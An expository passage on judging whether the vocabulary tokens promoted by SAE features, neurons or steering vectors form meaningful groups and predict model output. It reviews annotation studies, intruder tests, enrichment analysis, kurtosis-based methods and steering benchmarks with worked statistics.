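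Small shifts can sometimes matter a lot. If the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 50% and 49%, raising the second one's logit by just over 0.02 changes the output of a model that always picks the most likely token. Rounding can do the same, so researchers should check the effect on many prompts. Small effects can also accumulate over a long text. If an intervention raises a token's probability from 0.01% to 0.02% at every position, the difference at any one position is negligible, but over 1,000 positions the chance that the token appears at least once rises from 9.5% to 18.1%. For a token that ends the text or begins a refusal, that could be the intervention's most noticeable effect.

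## When do the shifted tokens form a meaningful group?

Almost any list of twenty tokens contains a few that seem related, so a visible theme is weak evidence on its own. The evidence is stronger if the group contains several different words rather than several spellings of one word, if random directions rarely produce an equally good group, and if someone could have defined the group without seeing the list.

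### What annotators saw in the lists

Each neuron in an MLP layer adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activity. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) projected such vectors onto the vocabulary. They asked graduate students in language processing to find patterns that occurred in at least four of the 30 highest-scoring tokens. The students described each pattern and classified it as semantic (mammals, for example) or syntactic (past-tense verbs, for example). For one of the two models, there was also a class for names. Each vector took them 8.5 minutes on average.

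The students annotated 160 vectors from WikiLM, a model with a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words, and 120 from GPT-2 small. For comparison, they annotated ten random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones.

| Share of tokens that fitted a pattern | WikiLM | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Real vectors | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |

People therefore found patterns for roughly a fifth of the tokens in random lists. In WikiLM, every pattern in the random lists was a group of names, probably because names make up so much of that vocabulary. In GPT-2, semantic patterns covered 4% of the random tokens and 24.9% of the real ones. A group of names was thus much weaker evidence of meaning than a group of animals would have been. The exact percentages matter less than the baseline being well above zero, because ten random vectors are a small sample and both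 models date from 2019.

The paper's only complete example of an annotation shows how much judgement the task involves. The annotator put 24 of the 30 tokens under "positions/directions", including "front", "rear" and "north" but also "before", "prior" and "Then", which are mostly about time. A second pattern, "naming", covered only "Name", "name" and "surname", one fewer than the minimum of four tokens, and two of these differ only in capitalization. The annotator left out "hind", which fits well with "fore" and "rear", perhaps because the dictionary note beside it described a fish. Geva and colleagues believe that their annotators missed patterns and that the true figures are higher, but this example suggests that annotators also counted some tokens and patterns they should have left out.

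### Finding the odd one out

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced a way to test whether words form a meaningful group without asking anyone to name a theme. The test was designed for topic models, which summarise a collection of documents as a set of topics, each with its own list of probable words. Participants saw five top words from one topic and an intruder, in random order, and had to pick the intruder. The intruder was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that it wouldn't stand out just for being rare. For example, most people pick "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow.

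Eight people took each test. If all eight guessed independently, each with a one-in-six chance of being right, at least four would be right only about 3% of the time. However, people can agree on a wrong answer. One topic from New York Times articles contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight participants picked "taxis", although it was one of the topic's own top words. Their wrong answer identifies the token that doesn't fit with the others.

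To test whether shifted tokens form a meaningful group, one can mix five top tokens from one intervention with a top token from another and ask people to find the intruder. The intruder should match the others in length, capitals and leading space, so that people can't identify it by form alone. Even then, a perfect score may mean little, because the five tokens may all be forms of one word. Anyone can spot an intruder added to " thank", " Thank", "thanks", "THANK" and "Thanks".

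The instructions also need to change. Chang and colleagues told participants to judge meaning and ignore grammar and spelling. That makes sense for topics, but it would rule out a real group such as verbs ending in "-ing". They also removed proper nouns, because participants in early trials needed too much encyclopedic knowledge, but lists of shifted tokens often include many names.

Recent work on SAE features has mostly moved the test from words to whole texts. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), a language model is given five passages and picks the one that doesn't belong with the texts that activate a feature. The paper uses passages because many features are active on several neighbouring tokens. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) reports accuracies between 0.76 and 0.86 for a similar test on a document-retrieval model. Both tests measure whether a feature's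 inputs belong together, so they don't show whether the tokens it promotes form a meaningful group.

### Scoring coherence automatically

A computer can score a list by averaging the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each pair of tokens. Liu and Deng used this as one of three criteria for selecting coherent lists. Their spelling criterion counts the single-character edits needed to turn one token into another.

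No natural cut-off separates coherent lists of tokens from incoherent ones. Liu and Deng inspected lists by hand, then set each threshold at the median value for features in the layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Half of that layer's features therefore pass each test, so the share of "coherent" features in a layer is meaningful only in comparison with other layers.

As a check on the labels, Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged 1,000 features that had passed and 1,000 that had failed in each of eight layers, without being told which were which. The check covered three models and both input and output tokens. Average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.83. With equal numbers of passes and failures, that means the judge and the scores agreed on about 91% of features. This is strong agreement, but both may be biased toward groups of similarly spelled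 tokens.

Two of their Gemma-2-9B lists illustrate that weakness. The list with " freezer" and " ice" has an average cosine similarity of 0.42 and a spelling similarity of 0.32. The list with " Ex" and " exh", whose tokens share little but their spelling, scores higher on both, at 0.48 and 0.33. The spelling score would also be low for a good semantic group such as " happy", " joyful" and " cheerful", because the words look nothing alike.

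Embedding similarity also partly reflects how the tokens were selected. Suppose a model uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, and ten tokens each have a cosine of 0.5 with the projected direction but otherwise have nothing in common. Their average cosine with one another will be 0.25, so a coherence score of 0.25 would not be evidence that they share anything beyond that direction.

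### Asking a language model for the theme

A language model asked what twenty tokens have in common will usually name a theme. The question implies that a theme exists, and assistants' training to be helpful probably also encourages them to name one. A vague enough label will fit almost any set of tokens. *DECODE* (2026), which studies how the automated interpretation of SAE features goes wrong, notes that explaining models are prone to giving unfaithful explanations.

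A feature dashboard published by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, shows a ranked list of tokens that probably don't form a meaningful group. At one end are "ilts", "assis", "ooters", "emade" and "itte", and at the other are "zl", "${", "KEY", "asta" and "SPONSORED". The label "code" would fit "${" and "KEY", but not "SPONSORED" or "asta". Nearly the same tokens appear at the ends of the list at every text position shown, though the two ends sometimes trade places, so the list is highly repeatable even though it probably isn't meaningful. The feature's inputs have a clearer pattern, since many of its strongest activations fall on the "://" of web addresses and the slashes of file paths.

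The remedy is to let the model answer "none" and to mix in lists that shouldn't have a theme, such as the top tokens of random directions projected through the same unembedding matrix. Twenty tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary would be too easy to reject, because they lack the accidental clusters that any direction picks out. Suppose the model names a theme for 80 of 100 real lists and 40 of 100 null lists. If it never misses a real theme and invents one for 40% of the lists without any, the share s of real lists with a theme satisfies

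s + 0.4 × (1 − s) = 0.8

which gives s = 0.67. About 67 of the real lists have a theme, and about 13 of the 80 labels are inventions. The calculation doesn't identify the 13, so the individual labels still need checking.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, describes a check for "descriptive collision", where an explanation also fits unrelated features. For token lists, a second model could receive the label with five lists and pick the one it describes. The label "words for cold things" should lead it to pick the freezer list. A label such as "common English words" would fit several lists, so the model's accuracy would fall towards chance, which is 20%.

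### The shape of the whole ranking

A list of twenty tokens leaves out more than 99.9% of the vocabulary. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, looked at all of it. They projected SAE features from layer 8 of GPT-2 small onto the vocabulary, which gives one score w for each of the 50,257 tokens. They then described the scores by their standard deviation σ and two further statistics:

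skewness = average of ((w − μ) / σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((w − μ) / σ)⁴

where μ is the mean. Skewness is positive when the longer tail is on the right, among the promoted tokens, and negative when it is on the left. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and rises when a few tokens lie far from the rest, because the fourth power gives them so much weight. For example, if 49,950 tokens follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and another 50 all score 8, the kurtosis is about 6.3. One token in a thousand is enough to double it.

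Bloom and Lin used these statistics to propose four kinds of feature:

| Kind | Shape of the scores | What the features seem to affect |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | Very high kurtosis, small spread | A few specific tokens, such as closing brackets or quotation marks |
| Prediction | High skewness, moderate spread | A set of tokens, such as digits, words in capitals or one verb form |
| Partition | Large spread, right skew, low kurtosis | About half the vocabulary, divided by leading space or capital letter |
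| Suppression | Left skew, low kurtosis | A set of tokens that the feature makes less likely |

They give no exact thresholds, didn't count how many features belong to each kind, and suspect that the suppression features may be partition features that depend more on context.

The tokens at the top of a list can fail to reveal what a feature does. Nothing in the dashboard for feature 4467 made its function obvious, but when Bloom and Lin plotted tokens with and without a leading space separately, it was clear that the feature promotes tokens without one. GPT-2 has 17,122 such tokens and 33,135 that begin with a space. The promoted group is the smaller one, which would explain why the scores are skewed to the right.

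Tokens without a leading space form a real group, which is useful to a model for predicting whether the text continues a word or begins a new one. No reader would recognize the group from ten tokens, because it is so large that any ten look unrelated.

### Token set enrichment analysis

Bloom and Lin's second method tests a group that the researcher has defined in advance. They borrowed it from biology, where researchers use it to check whether a set of related genes is unusually active in, say, cancer cells. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

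1. Define a set of tokens, such as all digits or common girls' names.
2. Sort the whole vocabulary by projected score, highest first.
3. Start a running sum at zero and go down the list. For each token in the set, add 1/n, where n is the size of the set. For every other token, subtract 1/(N − n), where N is the size of the vocabulary.
4. Take the value furthest from zero as the enrichment score.

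The running sum always ends at zero. If the set is concentrated near the top, the sum climbs early and the score is close to 1. If the set is concentrated near the bottom, the sum falls first and the score is close to −1. If the set is spread evenly, the sum stays near zero.

Here is the calculation for a vocabulary of ten tokens, three of which are "-ing" verbs:

| Rank | Token | In the set? | Running sum |
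|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | " running" | Yes | 0.33 |
| 2 | " eating" | Yes | 0.67 |
| 3 | " quickly" | No | 0.52 |
| 4 | " while" | No | 0.38 |
| 5 | " having" | Yes | 0.71 |
| 6–10 | Five other tokens | No | Falls to 0 |

The score of 0.71 is easier to reach than it seems. It only requires all three verbs to be among the first five tokens. Of the 120 ways to place three verbs in ten ranks, 10 meet that condition, so a random order would do at least as well 8% of the time.

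Bloom and Lin computed no p-values and set no threshold for significance. They say that in theory they should have computed p-values, but that this level of rigour was not appropriate so early in the work. That was reasonable for a search for interesting features, but they also describe high points in their plots as statistically significant, which is a stronger claim than their tests support.

A good way to get p-values is to score the same set of tokens on many random directions. This keeps the links between related tokens, which shuffling the tokens would break. It would also help with a problem that Bloom and Lin noticed, that some sets scored higher than others across features generally.

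They applied the method to the 5,000 features with the highest skewness. Among the verb sets, the highest score was feature 5382's, for verbs ending in "-ing". They built this set of 1,873 tokens with an automatic part-of-speech tagger, which was designed for words in sentences and wrongly included " Viking", "Ring" and "String". The feature did not promote those three. A set with mistakes can therefore still lead to the right feature, and it is worth checking the mismatched tokens before concluding that the feature is at fault.

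Feature 89 scored highly for tokens in capitals. Its top tokens had suggested only pairs of capital letters after a space, but the full distribution showed that it raised many kinds of capitalised tokens. The texts on which the feature improved the model's predictions also supported the broader description.

Feature 2896 seemed to promote boys' names and not girls' when Bloom and Lin tested the 300 most common American names of each kind. But these boys' names weren't the most promoted tokens. Titles such as "Mr" and less common boys' names also scored high, and the ten most suppressed tokens mostly concerned women. The feature was often active on punctuation after "he" or "his". It therefore seems to concern gender more broadly. Set enrichment can only test the sets in its library, and "boys' names" was the closest one.

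All these scores come from projection, so they describe direct effects, and they cover only one layer of one small model. The running sum needs only a ranking, so it works just as well on measured log-probability shifts.

### How much overlap is surprising?

A simpler test counts how many of the top 20 tokens belong to a set. Suppose a set has 300 tokens, the vocabulary has 50,000, and four of the top 20 are in the set. By chance, one would expect 20 × 300/50,000 = 0.12. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the probability of exactly k hits is

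C(300, k) × C(49,700, 20 − k) / C(50,000, 20)

The probability of four or more hits in a single comparison is about 6 in a million, but a researcher who tests 5,000 features against 100 sets makes 500,000 comparisons and should expect about three such results by chance.

| Hits in the top 20 | Chance in one comparison | Expected among 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 0.6% | 3,200 |
| 3 or more | 0.02% | 110 |
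| 4 or more | 0.0006% | 3 |
| 5 or more | 0.00001% | 0.05 |

About three comparisons would produce four hits even if no feature were related to any set. A table reporting only those three, each with its tiny p-value, would look convincing but provide no evidence that the features and sets were related. Five hits would be much better evidence if the 20 tokens were independent of one another, but they usually aren't.

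### Counting words instead of spellings

Many tokens are variants of the same word. In a typical vocabulary, " happy", "happy", " Happy" and "Happy" are four separate tokens with similar unembedding columns, so an intervention that raises the logit of one will usually raise the others. If these four are the hits in the overlap test, the researcher has only one independent observation.

The difference is easy to calculate in an extreme case. Suppose the 50,000 tokens are 12,500 words with four spellings each, and the four spellings always move together. The set of 300 tokens is then 75 words, and the top 20 tokens are five words. The four hits are a single word, and the chance that at least one of five random words belongs to the set is

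1 − (1 − 75/12,500)⁵ ≈ 3%

The chance of getting the same list has risen from 6 in a million to 3 in 100. Real variants don't move exactly together, so the true figure would be somewhere in between, but the larger one is safer to use.

One of the vectors that Geva and colleagues selected for promoting non-toxic language has these ten top tokens: "thank", "THANK", "thanks", "thank", "Thank", "apologies", "Thank", "thanks", "Thanks" and "apologise". The repeats differ in special characters that the paper doesn't print. The tokens come from only two word families, and they support the label "thanking" well but "politeness" only weakly, because the broader label depends on the two apology tokens. Under the rule of at least four tokens, "thank" alone would have qualified as a concept.

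One can count word families by removing leading spaces, ignoring capitals, and merging inflections such as "thank" and "thanks". The set and the rest of the vocabulary need the same treatment, or the probabilities will be wrong. A family's score should be the average over its variants, because taking the highest would favour words with many spellings, which have more chances of scoring high by chance.

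One should never merge variants that differ in the property the label describes. If the claim is that a feature promotes words in capitals, merging "TOKEN" with "token" removes the effect. Kept separate, the variants can be used as matched pairs to test the label. A feature for capitals should raise "TOKEN" more than "token" and "KEY" more than "key", and a feature for "-ing" verbs should raise " walking" more than " walk". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* makes the related point that a grammatical feature should track its contrast across different words, while a feature for one particular word need not generalize to others. If a feature favored the expected form in 45 of 50 verb pairs, the result would be hard to explain by the meaning of any one verb.

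Translations are a less obvious case. Liu and Deng show a Gemma feature whose top tokens include " your", "Your", " yours" and the corresponding words in Thai, Lithuanian and Korean. The foreign words make a link through spelling very unlikely, so they strengthen the claim that the feature concerns the meaning "your". They don't support a wider theme such as "pronouns", because they are all translations of the same word.

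### Word fragments

Fragments are easy to fit into a theme once a reader has one in mind. Another of Geva and colleagues' vectors promotes "transparency", "disclosure", "parency", "iquette" and "humility". After "transparency", a reader naturally takes "parency" as its ending and "iquette" as the end of "etiquette", and both readings are probably right. But " acco", which appears beside " association" and " connotations" in one of Liu and Deng's lists, could begin "accompany", "accommodate" or "according".

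A fairer procedure is to decide what each fragment stands for before looking at the rest of the list. One can search a large body of text for the token and count how often it occurs in each word. If 90% of its occurrences are in one word, it can count as that word. If no word dominates, it should count as unassigned, even if one of the possible words would fit the theme. This lowers the number of hits for the null lists too, so the comparison remains fair.

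Fragments can also show that a feature has more to do with how the tokeniser splits words than with a theme. Bloom and Lin's feature 18206 promotes girls' names and is especially active on the second piece of a split name. It was active on "ole" when it followed " Car" to make "Carole", but not on "ole" alone. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and compute output logits, so Bloom and Lin were unsure whether the feature mainly predicts names or combines the pieces of the current name.

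### Sets that overlap, and sets made from the list

A feature that scores highly for one set of tokens often scores highly for others too. Bloom and Lin's feature 18006 scored highly for both past-tense verbs and past participles. The two sets share most of their regular verbs, since a word like "walked" can be either. The feature seems to promote verbs about the past, but we can't tell from the scores whether it prefers one form. Only verbs whose two forms differ, such as "began" and "begun", could reveal a preference.

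The same problem arises when one set contains another. A feature that promotes words in all capitals will also score well for "starts with a capital letter". To check whether the larger set adds anything, one can remove the words in all capitals and recalculate the score. If the remaining words, such as "Token" and "Paris", are promoted no more than average, the narrower label is better.

Features can also divide a theme in meaningless ways. *DECODE* calls this incoherent splitting and gives the example of two features that are active on different subsets of mathematical terms, with no discernible distinction between the subsets. Someone who saw only one feature might invent a reason why its list includes some mathematical terms and not others. Before choosing a narrow label, it is therefore worth looking for features with nearly the same decoder direction and reading their lists together.

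The most serious mistake is to define the set after seeing the list, because this guarantees a significant result. Suppose the top 20 tokens include " river", " bank", " boat" and " mud". If a researcher then writes down 300 words "related to rivers", the set will include all four, and the overlap test will give a p-value of 6 in a million. That p-value is meaningless because the researcher could have written an equally good set for almost any four tokens that caught their attention.

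The list can still suggest a hypothesis if other data tests it. For example, one can take a theme from the top 20 tokens, get a set of words that fit it from a source independent of the list, such as a thesaurus entry, and test whether the set's remaining members rank high among the tokens from 21 downwards. Bloom and Lin found something similar with feature 18206, which also promoted " Nicole", " Louise" and "Lynn", names that weren't among their 300 girls' names. Such a test supports the label, but a random direction that happens to point towards a cluster of names would also pass it, so random directions are still needed as a comparison.

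### Lists with more than one theme

A list of tokens can contain two meaningful groups and still fail tests of coherence. Suppose five of the top ten tokens concern cold and five concern trust, and cosine similarity is 0.5 between tokens in the same group and zero between tokens in different groups. The average over all 45 pairs is then only 0.22. An intruder test would also fail, because a participant who sees three tokens about cold, two about trust and a real intruder has no clear odd one out. Geva and colleagues avoided this problem by letting annotators record several patterns for each vector, and found an average of 1.5 patterns per vector in WikiLM and 1.1 in GPT-2.

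Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, use kurtosis to find and separate such mixtures. In two open models, they compared random neurons with neurons from the same layers that earlier research had linked to single concepts. The typical single-concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. Kurtosis also rose sharply early in OLMo 2's training, so it reflects something the model learned.

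If a neuron's weight vector w mixes several concepts, there may be nearby vectors that each isolate one. Their method, ROTATE, looks for a vector v of the same length as w that minimises

−λ ln(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first part rewards a sharp group of tokens and the second keeps v close to the original neuron, with λ setting the balance. After finding a vector, ROTATE masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, up to 50 times per weight vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the vectors it finds "vocabulary channels". They also mask known under-trained tokens, because the search would otherwise be drawn to their extreme lengths. Unlike the sparse decomposition that accompanies the Jacobian lens, ROTATE doesn't have to build each part from the vectors of individual tokens.

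To test the output channels, they removed one from a neuron's weight vector, inserted the altered vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat its input, and counted how often the channel's top 50 tokens appeared. These tokens became 87–90% less frequent. When they removed a different channel from the same neuron, the tokens became 14–24% more frequent on average, with wide variation. The large drop is partly expected, because subtracting a direction necessarily lowers the scores of the tokens that align with it. The comparison with other channels is better evidence because it indicates that the groups are largely separate.

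Avrahamy and colleagues also tried a way to split a mixed list that takes less compute. They repeatedly took the top tokens from a neuron's projection, masked them, and treated the next batch as a new group. They then tested whether descriptions of these batches predicted which texts activate the neuron in Gemma-2, and the results were at or below chance. ROTATE scored 0.46 and 0.47 in the two layers they tested, against 0.17 and 0.24 for random channels. The test used the neurons' input weights, so it doesn't directly show how well either method would split a list of promoted tokens. Still, it is a reason to doubt that tokens 21 to 40 share a second theme just because tokens 1 to 20 share one.

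High kurtosis also doesn't guarantee that the tokens form a meaningful group. A sharp cluster could be the spellings of a single word, and because ROTATE searches for sharp clusters, it is unsurprising when it finds one. Low kurtosis doesn't rule out a meaningful group. If half the vocabulary scored around +1 and half around −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each half, the kurtosis would be only 1.7. A search for high kurtosis would miss this feature, even if every token in one half began with a space and no token in the other half did.

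## Do the shifted tokens predict what the model will then write?

The shifted tokens often predict the subject of the text but rarely much more. In the most direct test, a language model read descriptions based on token lists and tried to pick the matching steered text from three candidates. It succeeded for 37% to 72% of features, depending on the model and method, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. In other experiments, new vectors built to have the same top tokens as a working vector usually had less effect than the original.

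### Matching descriptions to steered text

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the three-candidate test in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. It had four steps:

1. Clamp a feature while the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", by up to 25 tokens each.
2. Repeat this at four clamp values, two positive and two negative, set so that the KL divergence from the unsteered next-token prediction is 0.25 or 0.5. This gives 12 texts.
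3. Produce 12 texts in the same way for each of two random features.
4. Give GPT-4o mini the description of the original feature and the three sets of texts, and ask which set matches.

The descriptions came from the texts that activate a feature most, from VocabProj (projecting the feature onto the vocabulary), from TokenChange (measuring how logits shift when the feature is clamped), or from a combination of these. The features were SAE features, except in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, where they were individual neurons. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, with 95% intervals of about ±2 to 3 points.

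| Features | Activating texts | VocabProj | TokenChange | VocabProj and TokenChange | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual stream | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 63.0 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-2 2B, MLP | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, residual stream | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 67.4 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 50.7 | 55.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, MLP neurons | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 | 44.3 | 44.6 |
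| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 44.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 40.9 | 37.2 |

A judge that guesses is right a third of the time, so these scores overstate how often the judge recognises the right text. If it recognises the text for a share s of features and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/3. Accuracies of 56.5% and 38.3% then correspond to s = 35% and 7%, and the best score in the table, 75.4%, corresponds to 63%.

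On this test, the paper's table doesn't support its claim that descriptions based on output tokens beat those based on activating texts "across all models and feature types", often by as much as 15 to 30 points. VocabProj or TokenChange alone leads by at most 8.9 points, for the neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, and the two combined lead by at most 13.8, in the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B. In the residual stream of Llama-3.1 8B, the activating texts beat VocabProj by 7.6 points. The larger gaps come from a companion test of how well each description predicts which sentences activate the feature, and the activating texts win that test easily. Combining all three sources helps more consistently, but part of that gain may come from the format, since the judge receives three descriptions joined together and needs only one to match.

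The design probably lowers the scores, because half of the texts come from negative clamps. These should make a promoted concept rarer, but a reader can't notice that an already rare word is missing from 25 tokens. A weak judge is a less likely explanation, because GPT-4o mini did better than the three graduate students who took the same test on 100 features. Drawing the alternatives from random features makes the test easier. Those features usually concern something quite different, so a vague description can be enough to win. For example, "food" would probably succeed for a feature that promotes only the names of cheeses.

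### When two descriptions are both right

A feature can respond to one concept and promote another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on sentences about business and financial competition but promotes the concept of war. Describing the feature from its activating texts would give a different answer than describing it from its promoted tokens, but both descriptions would be correct, because the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog post about their paper, describes a similar feature that is active on "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral" and promotes "week", "day" and "year", as in "election year".

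The researchers compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 Gemma features. The descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they covered different but compatible aspects of the feature, in another 23% the projected description was a more general version of the other, and in 13% they had no clear connection. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so unrelated pairs are probably more common among features in general.

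We can use a feature's token list to predict which word to expect and the texts that activate the feature to predict where to expect it. Which description predicts the model's text depends on whether the researcher clamps the feature. Clamping the war feature at every position makes it active regardless of context, so the model may write about war even after "I think". Without clamping, the feature matters mainly after words such as "trade".

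### Selecting features whose lists come true

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a cheap way to predict which lists will hold up. For each SAE feature, they project its direction onto the vocabulary and keep the top 20 tokens. They then compute two scores. The input score is

number of activating tokens that are among the 20 / number of activating tokens

where the activating tokens are the single most strongly activating token from each of 20 to 100 sentences. A high input score means that the list mostly repeats what the feature responds to.

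The output score measures whether the listed tokens become likely. The researchers run the prompt "In my experience," with and without a strong push along the feature, ten times the highest activity of any feature on that prompt. In each run they find the most likely of the 20 tokens, with rank r and probability p, and calculate

P = (1 − r / vocabulary size) × p

The output score is P with steering minus P without it. The rank term hardly matters, because in a vocabulary of 256,000, a token at rank 1,000 still has a factor of 0.996. The score is therefore nearly the gain in probability of the best listed token.

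Two features in Gemma-2 have token lists that look equally clear, but only one list predicts what the model writes under steering. The feature in layer 8 lists spellings of "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it moderately had no clear effect. Steering hard made the model repeat "school", with an occasional "primary school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature in layer 22 lists spellings of "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When steered with it at a well-chosen strength, the model continued "She saw" with a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

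Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the network, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. This fits the earlier finding that lists from early Gemma layers may describe what the model has just read.

They then generated texts of up to 20 tokens from 50 openings and counted how many listed tokens each contained. With all features included, the average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text, even though the researchers had tuned the strength for each feature. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to 1.1–1.4, while random subsets of the same size showed no improvement. Among late-layer features alone, the gain was smaller, from about 0.8 to the same 1.1–1.4, so the improvement doesn't come only from selecting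 late layers.

Counting listed tokens is a somewhat circular test, because the output score already measures whether one of those tokens becomes likely. Results on the AxBench benchmark are better evidence. There, a judge model rates steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether they contain the concept, follow the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. In Gemma-2 9B, excluding features with an output score below 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

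Selecting features raised the scores by factors of 1.9 and 1.2 over the researchers' own unselected features. The paper describes the improvement as two- to threefold because it compares the selected features with the lower SAE scores published by AxBench's developers. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored almost 1.08 in both layers.

### A score that ignores which tokens changed

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, asked whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six sparsity levels. They measured interpretability by having a judge model describe each feature from texts that activate it, then predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with the AxBench score.

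They compared the two measures with Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of SAEs and checks whether the more interpretable one also steers better. Ignoring ties,

tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

The rank correlation was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. The two rankings agreed on about 65% of the 4,005 pairs of SAEs, compared with the 50% expected from unrelated rankings. The correlation was strongest among SAEs with about 50 active features per token (0.54), and there was no clear correlation among those with 320 or more. This test compares whole SAEs, and its measure of interpretability concerns only the input, so it doesn't show how well a readable token list predicts an individual feature's effect.

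Wang and colleagues also proposed a way to select features that doesn't look at the list at all. They define token confidence over the k most likely next tokens as

Cₖ = −(1/k) × Σ ln pᵢ

and calculate how much it changes when they amplify a feature. They then steer with the features that cause the largest change in either direction.

| Features used for steering | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
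|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| High output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Large change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The size of a feature's effect was thus a better guide to steering than whether its projected tokens became likely. The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best. They report an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score, but the averages in the table give improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, so the 52.5% may be an average over individual SAEs.

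The paper interprets a lower Cₖ as higher confidence, but this isn't always true when k is above 1. With k = 2, a model that gives its top two tokens 98% and 1% has a Cₖ of 2.31. Two less certain models fall on either side of this value: one that gives two tokens 50% each has a Cₖ of 0.69, and one that spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens has a Cₖ of 4.61. The error doesn't affect the selection, which uses only the size of the change in Cₖ, but the sign of the change doesn't show whether a feature made the model more certain.

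After selection, tau fell to −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. But this second analysis compares interpretability with the percentage improvement from selection, and an SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage improvement. The result therefore doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the features that steer best.

### Rebuilding a vector from its top tokens

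*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether vectors with the same token list have the same effect, as they should if the list captures everything important about a vector. A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task, such as turning a singular noun into its plural, without any examples in the prompt. The projected lists look convincing, with plural nouns for the plural vector and past-tense verbs for the past-tense vector.

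The researchers kept only the top tokens of each projected distribution and used optimisation to find a new vector that projects to the same tokens with the same probabilities. They then added the new vector to the model in place of the original. Matching the top 100 tokens was usually not enough to make the model perform the task, so the original vector must contain something that its top tokens don't capture.

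Two vectors can give 100 tokens the same relative probabilities and still differ in many dimensions. As a rough count, matching those probabilities fixes 99 differences between logits, and each difference is one linear condition on the vector if we ignore normalisation. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, that leaves 3,997 in which the new vector can differ from the original, and later layers may respond to any of them. Matching a whole vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would constrain the vector much more tightly, so the experiment is mainly evidence against using short lists of tokens to predict what the model will write.

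*AlgoTrace* (2025) repeated the test with vectors for reasoning steps. In almost all cases, the vector rebuilt from the top 100 tokens had a smaller effect than the original. The exception was a vector for comparing or verifying, whose rebuilt version increased the number of comparisons in the text more than the original did. For that vector, the top tokens seem to explain the effect, perhaps because the behaviour consists largely of writing certain words.

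More recent results show that a vector can steer a model well even when the logit lens decodes it poorly, and that the reverse also happens. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) scores function vectors on both measures. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2, the vector for translating English into Spanish scored 0.92 for steering but 0.31 for the logit lens, while the vector for reversing a text's sentiment scored 0.36 for steering and 1.00 for the logit lens. On some tasks the two scores are close. The vector for plurals scored 1.00 for steering and 0.90 for the logit lens.

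### Effects that the next token doesn't show

A list of changed tokens describes one position, usually the end of the prompt, while the intervention may continue through hundreds of later tokens. The log-probability of a whole text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so small shifts in the same direction add up. If an intervention raises the log-probability of every token in a 200-token formal letter by 0.02, each shift is too small to stand out, but the total is 4, which makes the letter about 55 times as likely.

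Other effects appear only at a later token. Suppose someone asks for help and the model begins its answer with "I" 90% of the time, with or without the intervention. The baseline run then continues with " can" 80% of the time, and the intervened run with " cannot" 80% of the time. The list of shifted tokens at the end of the prompt is almost empty, even though most answers have changed from help to refusal.

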